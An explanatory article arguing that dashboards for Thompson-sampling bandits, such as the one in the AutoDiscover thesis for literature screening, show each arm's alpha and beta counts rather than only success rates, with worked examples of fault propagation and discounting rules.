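# Showing a learning algorithm's internal state instead of its success rate in monitoring tools

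## What does a learning system store, and what do monitoring tools usually show?

A learning system is a program that changes its later behaviour in response to data or rewards. Examples include spam filters and neural networks that learn to play video games. Developers usually watch such a program through a monitoring tool, which plots numbers over time. Some of those numbers describe results, such as the share of attempts that succeeded. Others are quantities inside the algorithm, which it updates after each piece of feedback and uses to make its next choice. Dashboards tend to show results most prominently. *AutoDiscover* (Vares, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Luxembourg, argues for plotting the internal quantities when debugging and presents a dashboard that does so.

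The thesis also supplies a convenient example, because the part of its system that makes the choices stores only two numbers per option.

### Picking a search strategy

Researchers who write a systematic literature review have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few papers that matter. AutoDiscover, the software in the thesis, recommends the next paper to read, and a human expert labels it relevant or irrelevant. The software has nine strategies for choosing that paper. One picks the paper that a predictive model rates most likely to be relevant, another picks the paper whose predicted relevance is most uncertain, and another looks for papers unlike any the expert has labelled. At each step, the system selects a strategy, uses it to pick a paper, and receives a reward of 1 if the paper is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Nobody knows beforehand which strategy will earn the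 most reward on a given collection.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of levers, each with its own unknown chance of a payout, and can learn those chances only by pulling the levers. The options are called "arms", and here each search strategy is an arm. The difficulty is balancing exploitation (using the arm that looks best on the evidence so far) with exploration (trying less familiar arms because one might be better).

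A purely exploiting, or greedy, algorithm always takes the arm with the highest estimate, so it can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates three arms that pay out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If a greedy algorithm happens to start with the 70% arm and gets two rewards in a row, it keeps pulling that arm, because the arm's estimate settles near 0.7 while the untried arms stay at their starting estimate of 0.5. The algorithm therefore probably never collects the evidence that the other arms pay out more often.

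### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids this problem by choosing partly at random, with more randomness where there is less evidence. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials, and academics largely ignored it for most of the next 80 years.

For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the arm's success rate, given the evidence so far. This distribution is the posterior. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, alpha and beta. They act as counts of successes and failures. Every arm in AutoDiscover starts at Beta(1,1), which is flat: all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. Each step then runs like this:

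1. Draw one random value from each arm's posterior.
2. Choose the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the chosen arm, adding 1 to its alpha after a success or 1 to its beta after a failure.

A posterior draw is a plausible success rate for the arm, such as 0.42. Readers can easily mistake it for a simulated reward of 0 or 1, so Russo and colleagues take care to distinguish the two.

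Here is one update by hand. Suppose the expert has read ten papers that one strategy picked, and three were relevant. Alpha goes from 1 to 1 + 3 = 4 and beta from 1 to 1 + 7 = 8, so the posterior is now Beta(4,8). Its mean is

alpha / (alpha + beta) = 4 / 12 = 1/3.

That is slightly above the raw success rate of 3/10, because the starting counts of one and one still pull the estimate towards a half. The variance is

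alpha × beta / ((alpha + beta)² × (alpha + beta + 1)) = 32 / (144 × 13) ≈ 0.017,

which means a standard deviation of about 0.13. With ten times the evidence, 30 successes and 70 failures, the posterior would be Beta(31,71). Its mean is about 0.30 and its standard deviation only about 0.045. Draws from Beta(4,8) therefore scatter widely and will now and then beat an arm with a higher mean, whereas draws from Beta(31,71) stay close to 0.30. Exploration fades on its own as the counts grow.

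### When old evidence misleads

That fading is desirable only if the arms stay the same, but in literature screening they change. AutoDiscover retrains its predictive model as labels come in. Vares expects a strategy that selects uncertain papers to do well early, when the model has seen few examples, and less well once the model's predictions are more certain.

Plain counts adapt to such a change slowly. A strategy with 60 successes in its first 100 tries has a posterior of Beta(61,41), with a mean of 0.60. If it then stops succeeding entirely, the posterior after 20 failures in a row is Beta(61,61), and the mean is still 0.50. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a paper on bandits that tune communication between graphics processors, describes the same lag in plain averages, which react to a switch only once fresh samples dilute the stale ones.

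The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks old evidence at each step so that recent rewards weigh more. AutoDiscover has one. The rule for applying it varies between implementations, which matters for debugging. Forgetting can also discard evidence that is still good. In *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, Gulati, Wang and Au (2026) give each arm two sets of counts, one with the full history and one discounted. The discounted counts influence choices only after a running statistical test supports using them. Removing that test increased their measure of lost reward by 38.4% on one suite of problems but reduced it by 7.5% on another, so forgetting without the test sometimes worked better.

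### State and outcome

Alpha and beta are state variables, which are quantities that the algorithm stores, updates and uses to choose its next step. An outcome is a result of the system's behaviour, such as a reward, an error or a loss value (a score for how wrong a model's predictions are). A state view displays state variables; Vares also uses the term "white-box". An outcome view displays outcomes or aggregates such as success rates. A tool can produce both views from a trace, which is a step-by-step log of state, choice and outcome. The trace should also include posterior draws, because each set of draws decides only one choice and is lost unless somebody logs it.

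Popular tools show both outcomes and internal state, but give outcomes more prominence. Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Its documentation page *Logger* lists a mean reward and a success rate, both averaged by default over the latest 100 episodes (complete attempts at a task). The logger can also print a few internals, such as the learning rate and, for one algorithm, the current fraction of random actions. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the equivalent page for another library, recommends the success rate per episode as "the truest measure of task performance". W&B's *Stable Baselines 3 PyTorch* describes an experiment tracker that records losses, rewards and histograms of gradients, which determine how training adjusts a network's weights.

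Developers of neural networks do sometimes see internals, but developers of bandit algorithms seem to see less. In *TS-Insight*, the short paper that introduced the dashboard, Vares, Durant and colleagues (2025) write that existing visualizations typically show only aggregate metrics such as cumulative regret. They offer no survey to support this, but it fits the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, which compares algorithms mostly through plots of regret.

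### One trace, three curves

The information an aggregate discards is easiest to see in a trace short enough to read in full, such as the invented one below. It has two strategies. "Similarity" favours papers like the relevant ones found so far, and "diversity" favours papers unlike any already labelled. Both start at Beta(1,1), with no discounting. The trace is simulated, so the true success rates are known to be 0.2 for similarity and 0.4 for diversity.

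| Step | Strategy chosen | Reward | Similarity (alpha, beta) | Diversity (alpha, beta) | Success rate so far | Mean of last 5 rewards | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | similarity | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.2 |
| 2 | similarity | 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.4 |
| 3 | diversity | 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | – | 0.4 |
| 4 | similarity | 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | – | 0.6 |
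| 5 | similarity | 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | similarity | 0 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | diversity | 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | similarity | 0 | 3, 5 | 2, 2 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | diversity | 0 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | similarity | 0 | 3, 6 | 2, 3 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The success rate is successes divided by attempts, which comes to 3/10 at the end regardless of the order of the rewards. The full curve preserves that order, since multiplying each point by its step number gives the count of successes so far. But the curve doesn't distinguish between the two strategies.

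A developer could plot a separate rate for each strategy, here 2/7 for similarity and 1/3 for diversity. This is better but still omits the amount of evidence, on which Thompson sampling depends heavily. Russo and colleagues give a case with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. The second and third both have a success rate of 0.4, but Thompson sampling would choose the second practically never and the third about 18% of the time, because five tries leave a real chance that the third arm's true rate is above 0.6.

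A moving average is the mean of only the most recent rewards, in this table the last five. It responds faster than the overall rate and discards everything older than its window. It can also mislead, because the same outcome can affect it differently at different steps. At steps 6 and 10, the system chooses similarity and gets no reward. The moving average halves at step 6, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the success from step 1 drops out of the window, but it doesn't change at step 10.

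Regret measures the expected success lost by choosing the wrong arm. Each step adds the best arm's true success rate minus the chosen arm's. Here, choosing diversity adds nothing, and choosing similarity adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) writes the total in two equivalent ways, as a sum over steps or as a sum over arms of each arm's shortfall times its number of pulls. The second gives 0.2 × 7 = 1.4.

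This curve ignores the rewards, so it would stay the same if every 0 and 1 in the table were flipped and the choices were kept. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls this version pseudo-regret and describes comparison with the arm that is best in expectation as more natural than comparison with the arm that did best on the realised rewards. The formula needs the true success rates, which a developer knows in a simulation but not in a live review. When the rates drift, there is no single best arm to compare with, so *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) measures regret against an imaginary player who picks the best arm at every instant.

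The state columns also leave out the order of outcomes. Similarity would end at Beta(3,6) after any sequence of two successes and five failures. But the algorithm doesn't use the order either. The four numbers in its state contain everything from the past that affects its next choice. That choice already leans towards diversity, which has a mean of 0.40 against 0.33 for similarity, even though similarity got seven of the ten steps.

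### Noticing and diagnosing

How much these losses matter depends on what the monitor is for. According to *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large web services, a monitoring system should address both what is broken and why. A display can be good for noticing a problem but poor for finding its cause, or the reverse.

The chapter describes monitoring a system's internals as essential for debugging. In its example, a web server responds slowly to requests that need a database. An engineer needs the database's response time measured both from the web server and inside the database to tell a slow database from a faulty network between the two machines. An average can even hide slow responses, since a service with a mean response time of a tenth of a second may take five seconds to answer one request in a hundred.

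A developer who sees the moving average in the table at 0.2 after step 10 may have reason to look closer. The cause could be bad luck, which is common over only ten papers. The similarity strategy might have run out of easy finds, or the collection might have few relevant papers left. A bug might also be crediting diversity's successes to similarity, which would skew every later choice. The moving average would be the same in each case. The developer can at least check for the bug quickly in the state columns, which show that diversity earned a reward at step 7 and that diversity's alpha, not similarity's, went up.

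## What is inference distance, and why should showing state shorten it?

Vares briefly defends this kind of check in the thesis, which appeared online in February 2026. The dashboard plots each arm's alpha and beta over time. Vares rejects a common alternative, plotting only the success rate or a moving average of the reward. Alpha and beta are "the direct object manipulated by the algorithm", so Vares argues that plotting them "minimizes inference distance for debugging" because users can verify the update logic itself and not only its aggregated effects.

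The thesis neither defines inference distance nor measures it. A workable definition is the amount of reasoning between what a display shows and what its user wants to check. That reasoning can include arithmetic, facts the user has to bring from elsewhere, and rival explanations the user has to rule out. For the suspected bug in the ten-step trace, the state columns leave a single comparison of neighbouring values, whereas no amount of reasoning from the success rate could settle the matter. ("Inferential distance", as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase, is a different idea: the gap in background knowledge between a person explaining something and a listener.)

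### How a fault gets lost on the way to the curve

A bug in a bandit program reaches an outcome curve through a chain of events. The faulty code has to run and leave a wrong value in the state. That value has to change a choice, the new choice has to change the reward, and the reward has to move the aggregate far enough for somebody to notice. The bug can go undetected at any of these steps.

Software testers worked out the first part of this chain for ordinary programs decades ago. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller give three conditions that must hold, in order, before a fault produces a wrong output: an input must make the faulty code run, running it must put an error in the program's data, and the error must reach the output. They call an error that disappears on the way "cancelled".

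In *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, Voas (1990) set out to find the places in a program where faults can easily hide. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) describes a technique that estimates the probability of each condition, named execution, infection and propagation. To estimate execution, a tool counts how often test inputs reach a given line. For infection, it makes small changes to the line and counts how often the resulting data differ. For propagation, it overwrites a variable with a random value just after the line and counts how often the output changes.

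Voas and Miller illustrate the method with an infection estimate of 0.345 (345 of 1,000 executions) and a propagation estimate of 0.3 (3 of 10). Suppose the line runs in half of all test runs, once in each. Then the chance that a run gives a wrong output is

0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3 ≈ 0.052,

or about one run in 19. A check on the data straight after the line doesn't need the last factor, so it catches the fault in 0.5 × 0.345 ≈ 0.17 of runs, or about one in six. Over ten runs, the chance of catching it at least once is 41% from the output and 85% from the data. These figures are rough, since artificial errors may spread differently from real ones.

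*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of cancellation. One line of a program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If the number is 5, the correct program gets 7 and the faulty one gets 15, and both leave a remainder of 3. If the number is 4, they get 6 and 12, which leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the fault becomes visible.

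How often an error vanishes before reaching a visible result seems to depend on how far the output is from the fault. Jahangirova and colleagues ran faulty and corrected versions of Java code side by side, using 386 real bugs. When they tested one method (a small unit of code) at a time, the rate was 0%. For the 132 bugs in a compiler, they also ran the whole program and checked only its final output, and the rate rose to 11.4%. They conclude that visible results are enough for checking single methods, but that tests of a whole system should check intermediate steps too. A success rate is much more like the whole program's final output, because it comes at the end of everything the program does.

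Errors can also persist unnoticed because nobody looks at them. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, planted more than 40,000 small faults in ten open-source projects and followed them through 1.1 million test runs. Once a fault had corrupted the data, the corruption lasted to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases, but often no test failed. In their example, a subscription program charges a customer correctly and then wrongly marks the membership as inactive. The test passes because it checks only the charge and the remaining balance. Du and colleagues estimate that 18.5% to 89.4% of the planted faults that escaped every test might have been caught by checking the corrupted data.

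### The same chain with chance added

In these studies, a correct program mostly gives the same output for the same input. Thompson sampling chooses at random and its rewards are also random, which weakens the signal further. Suppose the bug in the ten-step trace were real, and diversity's success at step 7 were added to similarity's alpha. The table compares the two versions of the program at step 8, using the true success rates of 0.2 for similarity and 0.4 for diversity.

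| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity (alpha, beta) | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Diversity (alpha, beta) | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Chance of choosing diversity | 59.5% | 27.8% |
| Chance of a reward | 31.9% | 25.6% |
| Expected mean of last 5 rewards | 0.464 | 0.451 |

The state is certainly wrong, with two of its four numbers off by a whole unit, but the choice of strategy may not change. If both programs turned the same random numbers into posterior draws by percentile, they would pick the same strategy about 68% of the time. The chance of a reward differs by 6.3 percentage points, which changes the expected moving average by about 0.013. That difference is too small to see, since a single reward moves the average by 0.2. Even if the 6.3-point gap persisted, the developer would need roughly 200 papers for it to reach two standard errors, and would have to know the correct rate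 to compare against.

The gap wouldn't stay at 6.3 points, because a learning program acts on its own mistakes. Diversity's alpha could never rise above 1, while its failures would keep adding up. The program would end up choosing similarity nearly every time, and its success rate would drift towards 0.2, while a correct program's would approach 0.4. This weakens the argument that outcomes hide faults, because some faults grow until the outcomes are plainly bad. But a live review has no standard of comparison for recognising a bad outcome, so a rate of 0.2 might just mean that relevant papers are scarce.

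### Working backwards

A developer who starts from a bad result has to follow the chain in reverse. *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) describes this as tracing a visible failure back through "infected" program states to the defect in the code. The developer often has to search thousands of variables, over what may be millions of successive states.

Seeing all those variables isn't enough to identify the wrong one. In Cleve and Zeller's example, a small sorting program receives the numbers 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. The defect is that the program passes its sorting routine a list length of three instead of two, so the routine also sorts a stray zero from the memory just past the end of the list. Changing that zero changes the output, which makes it a cause of the failure. But the wrong value is the list length, not the zero, which a correct program would never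 read.

Cleve and Zeller point out that nobody can tell whether a state is wrong without a specification of what it should be. They think it unlikely that any specification covers every variable at every moment of a run. Their method instead compares a failing run with a successful one and swaps values between them to find which differences matter.

Thompson sampling is an unusually easy case on both counts. AutoDiscover's bandit has nine strategies, and its state is 18 numbers. A run in the thesis covers 500 papers, so the complete history of that state is about 9,000 numbers, and the rule they should follow fits on two lines. Much of the appeal of Vares's argument comes from these facts, so the argument doesn't automatically carry over to a neural network with millions of numbers that have no readable meaning.

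### Checking one step at a time

The update rule also makes checking easy. Without discounting, each step adds 1 to one of the chosen arm's counts and leaves all other counts unchanged. The next state therefore depends only on the current state, the choice and the reward, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next choice.

A developer can therefore check any step by applying the rule to one row of the trace and comparing the result with the next row. Checking step 7 this way reveals a mistake made at that step, and the developer doesn't need to know what happened in steps 1 to 6 or what the true success rates are. If the starting counts are right and every step passes, every state in the run must be right.

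The choice is nearly as easy to check if the trace includes the posterior draws, because the chosen arm should have the highest draw. Checking the draws themselves is harder. Suppose a programmer has swapped the two parameters, so the code samples from Beta(8,4) for an arm whose posterior is Beta(4,8). A single draw of 0.5 is equally likely under either distribution, and the correct one can produce any value between 0 and 1. The developer would have to collect many draws and notice that they average about 2/3 instead of 1/3. So even finding a fault inside the algorithm sometimes requires an aggregate, though here it is an aggregate of internal values, and the success rate would still be a poor substitute.

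A success rate can't support the one-step check because many states share the same rate. With two strategies that both start at Beta(1,1), ten steps can end in 286 different states but only 11 different success rates. A rate of 0.30 fits 32 of those states. In one of them, diversity has succeeded three times out of three and similarity has failed seven times out of seven, so the program will choose diversity next with a probability of 99.8%. If the two strategies' results are swapped, that probability falls to 0.2%, but the success rate is still 0.30. Plotting the full curve adds only the order of the rewards, so all 32 states remain possible. With AutoDiscover's nine strategies, over a million states fit a rate of 0.30 after ten steps.

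Voas and Miller measure this with the domain/range ratio, which is the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. Operations that distil data, such as taking a remainder, have a high ratio. Their experiments suggested that faults are more likely to stay hidden when code has more possible inputs than outputs. They therefore advise designers to let a module (a self-contained part of a program) reveal as much of its internal state as is practical. They admit that this contradicts the common advice to hide a module's internal workings, and agree that hiding them makes software easier to move between systems and reduces errors where modules connect. A log or plot that only developers see avoids much of this conflict, because other modules needn't depend on it.

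### Distance depends on the question

Research on human-computer interaction has long recognized that some displays leave their users more work than others. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, describe a "gulf of evaluation" between what a system displays and what its user is trying to achieve. *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a university course page, divides crossing this gulf into perceiving the system's state, interpreting it, and evaluating it against a goal. Hutchins and colleagues use "semantic distance" for the amount of mental processing the user needs to decide whether the goal has been met. This is very close to inference distance as defined above, except that a developer's check takes the place of the goal.

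Their main example complicates the case for plotting state. A person wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the meter shows only the current level. The person can estimate the rate by watching the meter and remembering earlier readings, though a display of the rate would save that effort. The level is the tank's state and the rate is computed from it, so the raw state is the worse display for this person.

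Distance to the mechanism is therefore different from distance to the question. Distance to the mechanism is the number of computing steps between a plotted quantity and the variables that the algorithm reads and updates. For alpha and beta it is zero, whoever is looking. Distance to the question is inference distance, and it changes with what the user wants to know. Hutchins and colleagues similarly say that directness is never a property of the interface alone. In their example, a piano is more direct than a violin for someone who just wants to sound a middle C, because there is a key for it, but a musician who wants to play a piece well may find the violin more direct.

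For a literature review, the comparison might look like this:

| Question | Work needed from alpha and beta | Work needed from the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the last success go to the right strategy? | Compare two neighbouring values | Impossible |
| Which strategy will the program probably choose next? | Compare the means and spreads of the posteriors | Impossible |
| How many relevant papers has the expert found? | Subtract each arm's starting 1 from its alpha and add up the results; unreliable with discounting | Multiply by the number of papers read |
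| Is the review doing better than a random reading order? | Work out the overall success rate first | Compare with the share of relevant papers in the collection, if anyone knows it |

Vares's claim about debugging holds up well for the first two questions, but "minimizes" is too strong. A developer checking an update wants to know whether the counts changed by the right amount, but the plot shows the counts themselves. A program could apply the update rule to each row of the trace and plot the difference between the result and the next row. The difference would stay at zero as long as the code followed the rule, leaving the developer almost nothing to work out.

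Such a plot would be useless for most other purposes, and it would falsely reassure a programmer who had misunderstood the rule and written the same mistake into the check. Hutchins and colleagues describe a trade-off between very specialised displays, which lose generality, and very rich ones, which are hard to learn. Plotting alpha and beta is a reasonable compromise. It takes slightly more work than a dedicated check, but the developer can also use it to see how much evidence each arm has or to spot problems nobody thought to check for.

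Developers may not be good judges of these distances in their own work. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks of deleting a word and finds that the fingers have already typed the command "dw". They argue that practice makes a gulf easier to cross but doesn't narrow it. A developer who has read reward curves for years may likewise feel able to see in them what the algorithm is doing, when much of the insight comes from remembering earlier bugs. Timing developers as they look for known faults would be a better test. Vares proposes a similar study but doesn't run it.

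## Which faults show in the state but not in the success rate?

Faults in forgetting are especially hard to see in outcomes, because much of the forgetting happens to idle arms, which the program isn't currently choosing. An idle arm produces no rewards, so its success rate can't change, but its alpha and beta can. One realistic fault is confusing the rules for discounting old evidence, since Vares's thesis, the short paper on its dashboard, and an earlier paper that both cite each give a different rule.

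### Three rules for forgetting

Raj and Kalyani store an arm's successes S and failures F separately from the prior, the starting counts of 1 and 1. At every step, their program multiplies S and F by the discount factor gamma for every arm, then adds the new result to the chosen arm's counts. The prior comes in only when the program draws from the posterior, so

alpha = 1 + S and beta = 1 + F.

This is a prior-keeping rule, since the starting counts never shrink.

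Vares and colleagues instead multiply each arm's alpha and beta themselves by gamma before each update. This is a prior-shrinking rule, because the starting counts shrink along with the evidence.

In equations 3 and 4 of the thesis, Vares updates only the arm that the program has just chosen:

new alpha = gamma × old alpha + reward

new beta = gamma × old beta + (1 − reward)

Under this chosen-arm rule, an idle arm keeps its old counts indefinitely. But according to Vares's text, the counts of idle arms decay, and dashboard users can check for that decay.

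Discounting only the chosen arm is sometimes appropriate. Raj and Kalyani describe an older algorithm, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, that does so once the arm's counts pass a threshold. They consider it suited to "rested" problems, where an arm's success rate changes only when the program uses that arm. In a "restless" problem, any arm can change at any time. Literature screening looks restless, because retraining the predictive model can affect every strategy, including idle ones. A program that discounts only the chosen arm could therefore be slow to detect when a previously failing strategy has become useful.

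The rules are easy to mix up on paper. Vares prefers to multiply alpha directly by gamma, as the simpler and well-established method, and cites Raj and Kalyani as a precedent. But Raj and Kalyani's rule is the same as the alternative Vares mentions from the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, which replaces alpha with a weighted average of its current and starting values. If gamma is 0.95, alpha is 31 and its starting value is 1, the weighted average is 0.95 × 31 + 0.05 × 1 = 29.5, and Raj and Kalyani's rule gives 1 + 0.95 × 30 = 29.5. Direct multiplication gives 0.95 × 31 = 29.45.

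### One idle arm

Suppose a strategy has the Beta(31,71) posterior from the earlier example, built up from 30 successes and 70 failures without discounting. The developer then sets gamma to 0.95, and the program chooses other strategies for the next 20 steps. Discounting over those steps multiplies old evidence by 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358. Under the prior-keeping rule, the result is

alpha = 1 + 30 × 0.358 ≈ 11.8

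beta = 1 + 70 × 0.358 ≈ 26.1.

The table compares the three rules.

| | Prior-keeping | Prior-shrinking | Chosen-arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, beta at the start | 31, 71 | 31, 71 | 31, 71 |
| After 1 idle step | 29.50, 67.50 | 29.45, 67.45 | 31, 71 |
| After 20 idle steps | 11.8, 26.1 | 11.1, 25.5 | 31, 71 |
| Posterior mean after 20 steps | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Standard deviation after 20 steps | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
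| Success rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In a plot of alpha, the developer can tell the chosen-arm rule from the other two after a single idle step, because the line either stays at 31 or drops to about 29.5. No randomness is involved, so the developer doesn't need more data to be sure.

The prior-keeping and prior-shrinking rules are much harder to tell apart, since 29.50 and 29.45 look the same on most plots. The developer would need the logged numbers or a longer idle period.

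A flat line can also mean that somebody left gamma at 1, so the program never discounts old results. You can tell which cause is right the next time the program chooses this strategy. After a success, alpha becomes 0.95 × 31 + 1 = 30.45 under the chosen-arm rule, but 32 if gamma is 1. If the code accidentally runs the prior-keeping discount twice per step, alpha falls to 28.1 after one idle step instead of 29.5. In all these cases, the strategy's success rate is the same as in a correct program.

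A plot of internal values can miss the fault too if it shows only posterior means. The mean moves only from 0.304 to 0.311 under the prior-keeping rule and doesn't move under the others. Raj and Kalyani designed their discounting to keep an idle arm's mean almost constant while its variance grows, so that the program sometimes returns to a neglected arm without favouring it. The plot has to include the amount of evidence, as alpha and beta do, or the spread of the posterior.

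The drop in alpha is easier to see in this example than it would usually be. With gamma at 0.95 from the start, an arm's discounted evidence can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 pulls' worth, because at that level each step removes as much as a new result adds. The strategy in the example has 100 pulls' worth only because its record predates the discounting. A more typical one might have 6 discounted successes and 14 discounted failures. Its alpha would drop from 7 to 6.7 after one idle step, which is easy to overlook, but the drop to about 3.2 after 20 idle steps would be noticeable.

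State plots also give a clue about how AutoDiscover updates its state. Vares describes a run in which one strategy's beta starts to fall while the program isn't choosing that strategy. This can't happen under equations 3 and 4, so the program behind the plot probably doesn't follow them literally. Vares also points to another strategy's falling alpha, but this is weaker evidence because the program chose that strategy again during the decline and it failed, and all three rules lower a chosen strategy's alpha after a failure. The strategies' success rates couldn't have shown whether the program follows the equations.

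### What happens after long idleness

Under the prior-keeping rule, an idle strategy's distribution gradually returns to the flat Beta(1,1). After 200 idle steps, the example strategy's alpha and beta are within 0.003 of 1, so the program treats the strategy almost as if it were untried.

Under the prior-shrinking rule, alpha and beta keep falling towards zero. Once both are below 1, the posterior becomes U-shaped, with most of the probability near 0 and 1. The example strategy reaches this point after 84 idle steps. An arm whose counts built up with gamma at 0.95 from the beginning reaches it within 59. Vares searched for good settings with gamma as low as 0.88, and at that value 17 idle steps are enough.

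After 200 idle steps, the example strategy's posterior is roughly Beta(0.001, 0.002). About 30% of its draws are practically 1 and the rest are practically 0. A draw of practically 1 is higher than nearly any other strategy's draw, so the program will choose this strategy about 30% of the time, even if another strategy is far better.

The next result then outweighs the previous hundred. If the strategy fails, its posterior mean drops to about 0.001 and the program almost never chooses it again. If it succeeds, the mean jumps to about 0.998 and the program keeps choosing it at least until it fails.

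Shrinking the prior also affects arms in regular use. Suppose a new strategy fails 20 times in a row, which is common when relevant papers are rare. With gamma at 0.95, its posterior mean is 0.067 under the prior-keeping rule but 0.026 under either of the others. The program therefore drops the strategy sooner under those two rules, though the success rate is zero under all three.

Vares mentions a lower bound on the counts "to prevent zero-division errors". Without it, the posterior mean would approach zero divided by zero. The need for this bound also suggests that the program shrinks the prior, since alpha and beta never fall below 1 under the rule that keeps the prior.

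The value of the floor matters a lot. A floor of 1 would leave a long-idle arm at Beta(1, 1), as the prior-keeping rule does. A floor of 0.01 would also prevent the division error, but it would leave the arm at Beta(0.01, 0.01). About 48% of draws from that distribution are above 0.99, so the arm would win nearly half the time even if its record was poor.

Vares and colleagues published a possible example of this. At one step, the program chose a strategy whose draw was close to 1.0 over the one with the highest posterior mean. The paper it picked was relevant, and the program chose that strategy more often afterwards. Vares and colleagues present the step as exploration, but a U-shaped posterior would also produce an extreme draw, followed by a run of selections after a single success. The strategy's alpha and beta just before the draw would show which explanation is right.

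Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, cap the spread instead, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the arm's discounted number of pulls. While an arm is idle, its mean doesn't change but N shrinks, so without the cap its standard deviation would grow without limit. A developer who plots the standard deviation can check that it stops at the cap.

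### How little of the fault reaches the success rate

The example strategy's own success rate stays at 0.30 while the strategy is idle. A moving average over its last 20 pulls doesn't change either, and a moving average over the last 20 steps has no data once the strategy has been idle for 20 steps.

Any sign of the wrong rule must therefore come through the program's choices. Suppose the current favourite succeeds half the time and has a discounted record of 10 successes and 10 failures. With the chosen-arm rule, the program has about a 5% chance of picking the idle strategy at the next step. With the prior-keeping rule, that chance is about 7% after 20 idle steps and 14% after 40.

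If the true success rates are still 0.5 and 0.3, the expected success rate after 20 idle steps is 0.490 with the chosen-arm rule and 0.486 with the prior-keeping rule. So a developer who wanted the prior-keeping rule but coded the chosen-arm rule by mistake would see a slightly higher success rate. Exploration lowers the success rate now and helps later only if the neglected strategy has improved.

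The fault does harm if the strategy has improved, because the program is slow to change its estimate. After 40 idle steps, one success raises the posterior mean from 0.327 to 0.372 under the prior-keeping rule, but only from 0.304 to 0.311 under the chosen-arm rule. The overall success rate stays near 0.5, which looks healthy to anyone who doesn't know a better strategy is available.

Suppose the fault eventually costs a tenth of the relevant papers, so that the overall success rate is 0.27 instead of 0.30. The usual formula for the number of pulls needed to tell two success rates apart is

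n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.27,

n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,550

for each version of the program. At 500 papers per run, this means about seven runs with each version. At a minute per paper, an expert would spend almost 120 hours labelling them. The number also grows quickly as the gap narrows. Telling 0.490 from 0.485 would take about 157,000 pulls per version.

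These figures are rough, because the formula assumes independent pulls. In a bandit program, each choice depends on earlier rewards.

Outcomes are a much more practical test in a simulator, where pulls take almost no time. Raj and Kalyani compared their algorithm with Dynamic Thompson Sampling in simulation, averaging 5,000 runs on problems with four arms. When the arms' success rates rose and fell in waves, Dynamic Thompson Sampling's average regret grew over time, while their algorithm's stayed low. This is decent evidence that discounting only the chosen arm can hurt performance in restless problems, though the two algorithms also differ in the threshold.

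Even good outcome data can leave the cause of a fault unclear. In a problem with abrupt changes, Raj and Kalyani found that regret was highest with gamma at 0.95, rather than at 1, where the algorithm forgets nothing. They call this surprising and suggest that the algorithm has difficulty forgetting the past at that setting. The regret curve can't confirm this explanation, but a trace of the counts would at least show how much old evidence remained at each change.

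### Moving averages lag, and so do discounted counts

A moving average might seem a good way to catch a fault that lowers the success rate, but it responds gradually. Suppose a bug suddenly reduces the true success rate from 0.30 to 0.20. With a window of w steps, the expected moving average k steps later is

0.30 − 0.10 × k/w, until k reaches w.

With a window of 100, the default in Stable-Baselines3, the expected average is 0.25 after 50 steps and reaches 0.20 only after 100.

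A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. At a success rate of 0.30, the standard deviation of an average over w independent rewards is √(0.21/w), which is about 0.046 for a window of 100 and 0.10 for a window of 20. The 20-step average would show the full drop within 20 steps, but its random variation is as large as the drop.

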